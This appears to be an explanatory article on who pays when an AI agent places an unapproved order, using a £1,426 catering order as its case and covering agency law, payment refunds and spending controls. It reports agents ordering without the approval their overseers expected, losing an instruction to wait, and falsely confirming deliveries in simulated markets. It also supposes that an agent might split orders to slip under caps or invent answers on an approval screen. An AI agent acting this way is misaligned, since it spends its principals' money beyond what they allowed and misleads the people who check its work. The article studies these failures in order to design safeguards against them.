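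A Scottish case from 2021 closely resembles the catering order, although its agents were human. Brexit Party candidates had ordered advertising on vans and bikes from a company called VMS. The party refused to pay because the candidates hadn't obtained the advance approval its procedures required. According to *A Number of Interesting Puzzles involving the Law of Agency* (2023), the sheriff agreed that the candidates had no express authority for the disputed orders, but he still made the party pay because the candidates had apparent authority.

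The same article raises the possibility that the candidates weren't the party's agents and had made the contracts for themselves. Software can't make a contract for itself, so if the principal isn't bound, nobody is.

Suppliers don't always win these cases. In one, a buyer thought it had agreed to purchase some engines but had dealt with a fraudster, and the court found that the seller had done nothing to suggest that this person could act for it. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* summarises the rule that an agent "cannot ordinarily authorise itself". An e-mail in which an AI agent introduces itself as head of catering is therefore not enough to establish its authority. But a principal can create the appearance of authority through its conduct. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations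 made by agent* reports that the court held a payment company liable on this basis for its agent's deceitful statements in *Giwa v JNFX*, decided in 2025.

The Manchester website lists Gaskell as "Organiser & Host" and calls it an event director. A caterer who read that could reasonably conclude that Gaskell was allowed to order food. But a different agent placed the order, and the caterer may never have looked at the website. Gaskell may also have written the page itself, in which case the people in charge could argue that it had authorised itself. That argument would be weak if they knew about the page and left it online.

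Even if the order did not bind the organisers when it was placed, they could have become bound by it later. A principal who learns of an unauthorised order and accepts it, for instance by serving the food, normally has to pay for it.

If they had refused the food and the agent had neither kind of authority, the caterer would be in a worse position than with a human buyer, because it can usually sue a person who falsely claims to act for someone else but can't sue a program. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, calls such cases "liability gaps", meaning no person or company is liable for the harm. Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* reports that the commission expects these gaps to become a concern as AI grows more autonomous.

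### American law and recent guidance

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows a program to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what it did. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* calls it well settled that software can make contracts for its users, and adds that ordinary agency law may also apply.

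The act answers the objection that no human read the e-mail, but it is less helpful on whether the principal had authorised this order. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* argues that many apparent problems of contract formation are really problems of identity and authority. In Manchester, a caterer would have had to find out whether its customer was the student, all three of the people overseeing the agents, or some organisation. If an agent signs its e-mails with only its own name, the supplier has to guess who the customer is.

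American law is making it harder for companies to blame their software. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) mentions a recent California law that bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm. The firm expects that courts and regulators will generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible, though it calls the law unsettled.

British guidance from 2026 is mostly similar. In March the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance covers businesses that use agents to deal with customers, so it would apply to a shop whose agent promised a refund and then withheld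 it. It doesn't settle whether a caterer can enforce an order placed by an agent.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published its final statement on liability for AI on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce concludes that existing contract and negligence law can handle most cases. It also concludes that principals are not vicariously liable for their AI agents in the way employers are for wrongs committed by their staff. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it reasons that a person can be vicariously liable only for another legal person, and an AI isn't one. Holder and McDonald had used vicarious liability, a common explanation, to argue that a principal is liable for its AI agent's breaches of contract.

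The disagreement matters little to an unpaid caterer. If the order binds the organisers, they are parties to the contract and owe the price directly. The disagreement matters more when an agent harms someone who has no contract with its principal. The injured person would usually have to show that the principal itself was negligent, for example by letting the agent act without supervision.

The taskforce's statement doesn't bind judges, although Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it. No English court seems to have ruled on an order that a language model placed without permission. The principal will most likely have to pay if it presented the agent as its representative and the supplier had no reason to doubt the order. The supplier runs the greater risk if it accepts an order from an unknown agent without finding out who the agent is acting for.

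### Undoing an order or recovering the money

A principal who is bound by an order might still want to cancel it because the agent made a mistake. According to Holder and McDonald, if only one side was mistaken, the contract normally stands in English law unless the other side knew of the mistake. An order of £1,426 for an evening event looks normal to a caterer. If the agent had accidentally added two zeros, the principal might be able to cancel, because the caterer would probably have realised that something was wrong.

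If the agent has already paid, a British consumer's chance of a refund depends on how it paid. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, explains that a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. This holds even if an AI chose the goods and filled the basket. A user who approves a payment to the wrong caterer with a fingerprint is therefore usually bound by it.

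Payment providers must refund unauthorised payments unless they can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. They must generally also refund a payment if they skipped strong customer authentication that the rules required. But consumers who give an agent free use of a card may not have this protection. Coyle cites decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial companies, suggesting that if a customer gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN, the payments that person makes can count as authorised.

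Consumers are better off during a dispute if they paid by credit card, because the card issuer commonly suspends the charge while it investigates. With a debit card or bank transfer, the money has already left the account. Disputing a payment doesn't help someone who still owes a caterer under an invoice, since there is no payment to reverse.

Fraud against the agent is a harder problem. Britain has a scheme to reimburse people tricked into transferring money to fraudsters. But if a fraudster sends the agent a fake catering invoice and the agent pays it, the payment may count as authorised even though the consumer made no decision at the time and wasn't deceived. Coyle warns that such losses could fall outside all existing protections.

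The agent's developer is also unlikely to pay. The European Union has extended strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to software and AI, and member states must apply the change by December 2026. But this liability doesn't cover money lost purely through a mistaken payment. In Britain, strict product liability generally doesn't extend to AI services. Coyle expects many consumer disputes to end in a repair, a repeat of the service or a price reduction. A price reduction wouldn't help much with a £1,426 order, and OpenClaw users have no price to reduce because the software is free.

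A developer could face a stronger claim if its assistant steered users towards purchases that earned the developer more money while presenting them as what the users had asked for. Coyle thinks this could amount to fraudulent misrepresentation in rare cases.

### The catering order under each control

It is better to prevent an unapproved order than to try to recover the money afterward, which is difficult. The controls below differ mainly in whether they act on the payment or on the message that creates the debt.

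Giving the agent a separate balance limits how much it can lose. If its account held £500, a card payment of £1,426 would fail. The right balance depends on the job. The $1,000 budget for the 2026 event in San Francisco wouldn't have covered the Manchester order, but the $100,000 that Luna received for its shop would have covered more than 50 orders of that size.

A cap on each purchase protects a larger balance from a single bad order. A £200 cap, for example, would block a £1,426 food order. But an agent trying to finish its task might split the food into eight orders of £178.25, which would all pass, so the agent also needs a daily or weekly spending limit. A low cap also blocks sensible purchases, since few caterers can feed a large meetup for £200.

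A list of approved sellers works well against fraudsters and strange purchases. It would have stopped this order only if the caterer wasn't on the list, and an organiser who wanted food at the event might well have included the caterer.

Requiring human approval above a spending threshold seems to fit the Manchester case best, because the problem was an unapproved order. But the team evidently expected the agent to ask, and it didn't. If that expectation existed only as an instruction to the model, the agent could have overlooked or lost it, as Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait. Approval is dependable only if the scaffold or the payment company blocks the purchase until a person responds.

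Signed payment mandates make a user's approval harder to fake or alter. Google announced the best-known system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. When the user is present, they sign a mandate that lists the exact items and price. The signature is cryptographic, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the basket afterwards. If the agent will buy while the user is absent, the user signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price.

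The order would have failed under a mandate for an exact basket unless a person had signed it, but it would have gone through under an advance mandate for "catering for the meetup, up to £1,500". A signed mandate is also good evidence of what the user authorised. The user can use it to show that the agent exceeded the mandate, and a payment provider can use it to show that the user consented to a purchase they now regret.

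The Agentic Commerce Protocol, announced by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe in September 2025, lets an agent give a seller a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, helps sellers recognise legitimate agents. By late 2026, ChatGPT Wallet asked for approval of each purchase, and Mercury's cards enforced limits on budget, seller and category.

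All of these act when money moves, so an order by e-mail bypasses them. The table shows the difference.

| Control | If the agent pays by card | If the agent accepts a quote by e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate balance of £500 | Stops the order | The debt arises anyway |
| Cap of £200 per purchase | Stops it, unless the agent splits it | The debt arises anyway |
| Approved sellers | Stops it if the caterer isn't listed | Works only if the mail system has the same list |
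| Approval of payments above £100 | Stops it if the person refuses | The person first sees the order as an invoice |
| Mandate for an exact basket | Stops it if nobody signs | Works only if the caterer insists on a mandate |
| Approval of messages to suppliers | Doesn't apply to orders on a website | Stops it if the person refuses |

If the Manchester agent did order by e-mail, the most reliable control would have been requiring a person to approve its messages to suppliers. The scaffold can save these messages as drafts for a person to send. After the complaints about unsolicited e-mail, AI Digest added a similar control to the AI Village, a tool for requesting approval to contact strangers.

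A simpler precaution relies on the law on apparent authority. The scaffold could add a line to every outgoing e-mail stating that an order is valid only with a reference number issued by a named person. A caterer who has read that line can hardly claim to have believed the agent could order alone. The scaffold has to add the line and keep the number out of the agent's reach, because a model could omit the line or make up a number. The notice also gives the supplier someone to call, which would have helped in Manchester even if the order had been genuine.

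### Whether the food was needed and whether it arrived

An order can pass every control in the table and still waste money. At £12 a head, £1,426 buys food for about 119 people. If only 40 had turned up, the organisers would have thrown away about £950 of it. A payment system can compare the price with a limit, but it has no information about how many guests to expect. A person asked to approve the purchase often won't have it either, unless the agent includes the number of sign-ups and an estimate of how many will come.

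The approval screen could include more than the total. For a catering order, it might show the price per head, the headcount and its source, and whether the venue allows outside food, which a hotel may well not. The agent can fill in these lines from its correspondence, and the approver would know from an empty line that nobody had checked. But the agent may invent an answer rather than leave a line empty, so each line should link to the message it came from.

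Mandates and card limits control what the agent spends, but they don't ensure that the food arrives. The simplest safeguard for delivery is to hold back some of the money. With a 25 per cent deposit, the organiser pays £356.50 in advance and the remaining £1,069.50 after someone at the venue confirms that the food has arrived. The caterer then has a reason to answer the phone on the evening of the event. The agent shouldn't confirm delivery itself, because agents in simulated markets often confirmed deliveries that hadn't happened.

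Good records help in later disputes. Baker McKenzie advises companies to build authority limits, human oversight and logs into their agents from the start. The Manchester case shows why the agent shouldn't be able to send those logs to anyone who asks. The scaffold should write them to a place where only people can read or share them.

### The price of approvals

Requiring a person's approval has prevented losses, such as the sale of MacBooks for $5 in Andon Labs' office shops. But a person can approve a purchase because the agent sounds sure, or without reading the request.

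There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read an agent's purchase requests. Seymour Cash, the manager agent in Project Vend, approved most requests for leniency, but it was a language model and may have been more compliant than a person. For people, the number of requests probably matters a great deal, because someone who has approved 30 correct orders for paper cups has little reason to study the next one, even if it is the order for £1,426.

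Waiting for approval also delays the work, as it did in the AI Village's 2026 fundraiser. A caterer may hold a date for only a day, so an agent that waits over the weekend for an answer can lose the booking.

These delays are the best argument for giving agents more freedom. Participants in *Choose Your Agent* gained the most when an agent negotiated for them. Project Deal's agents also traded without asking anyone, though the stakes were low.

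Requiring approval only for purchases above a certain price can save most of the effort, but it needs to be combined with a limit on total unapproved spending. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month, 36 of them under £50, and each approval takes two minutes. Approving everything takes 80 minutes. If only purchases of £50 or more need approval, the person spends eight minutes and has time to read the four requests properly. But the 36 unapproved purchases could still total almost £1,800. A monthly limit of £300 on unapproved spending removes most of that risk and keeps the time saved.

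It makes sense to limit an agent by type of action as well as by amount. Härting's *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping* advises companies to decide which steps an agent may take alone, and lists negotiating prices, placing orders and accepting contracts as separate examples. Asking ten caterers for quotes is tedious, so people tend to skip it, but it commits nobody. An agent can do it unsupervised and save the person it works for hours. Accepting a quote takes one e-mail, so leaving that step to a person adds little work.

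That division would have suited the Manchester meetup. The agents could have collected menus and prices all week, and one of the three people overseeing them would have had to read one message before anyone owed £1,426. It works less well for an agent that buys small things every day, because limiting the agent's balance is more practical than having a person check each purchase. An agent with £300 and permission to buy cups, name badges and printer paper will sometimes buy the wrong ones, and its principal can decide in advance that accepting those mistakes is better than checking every order.
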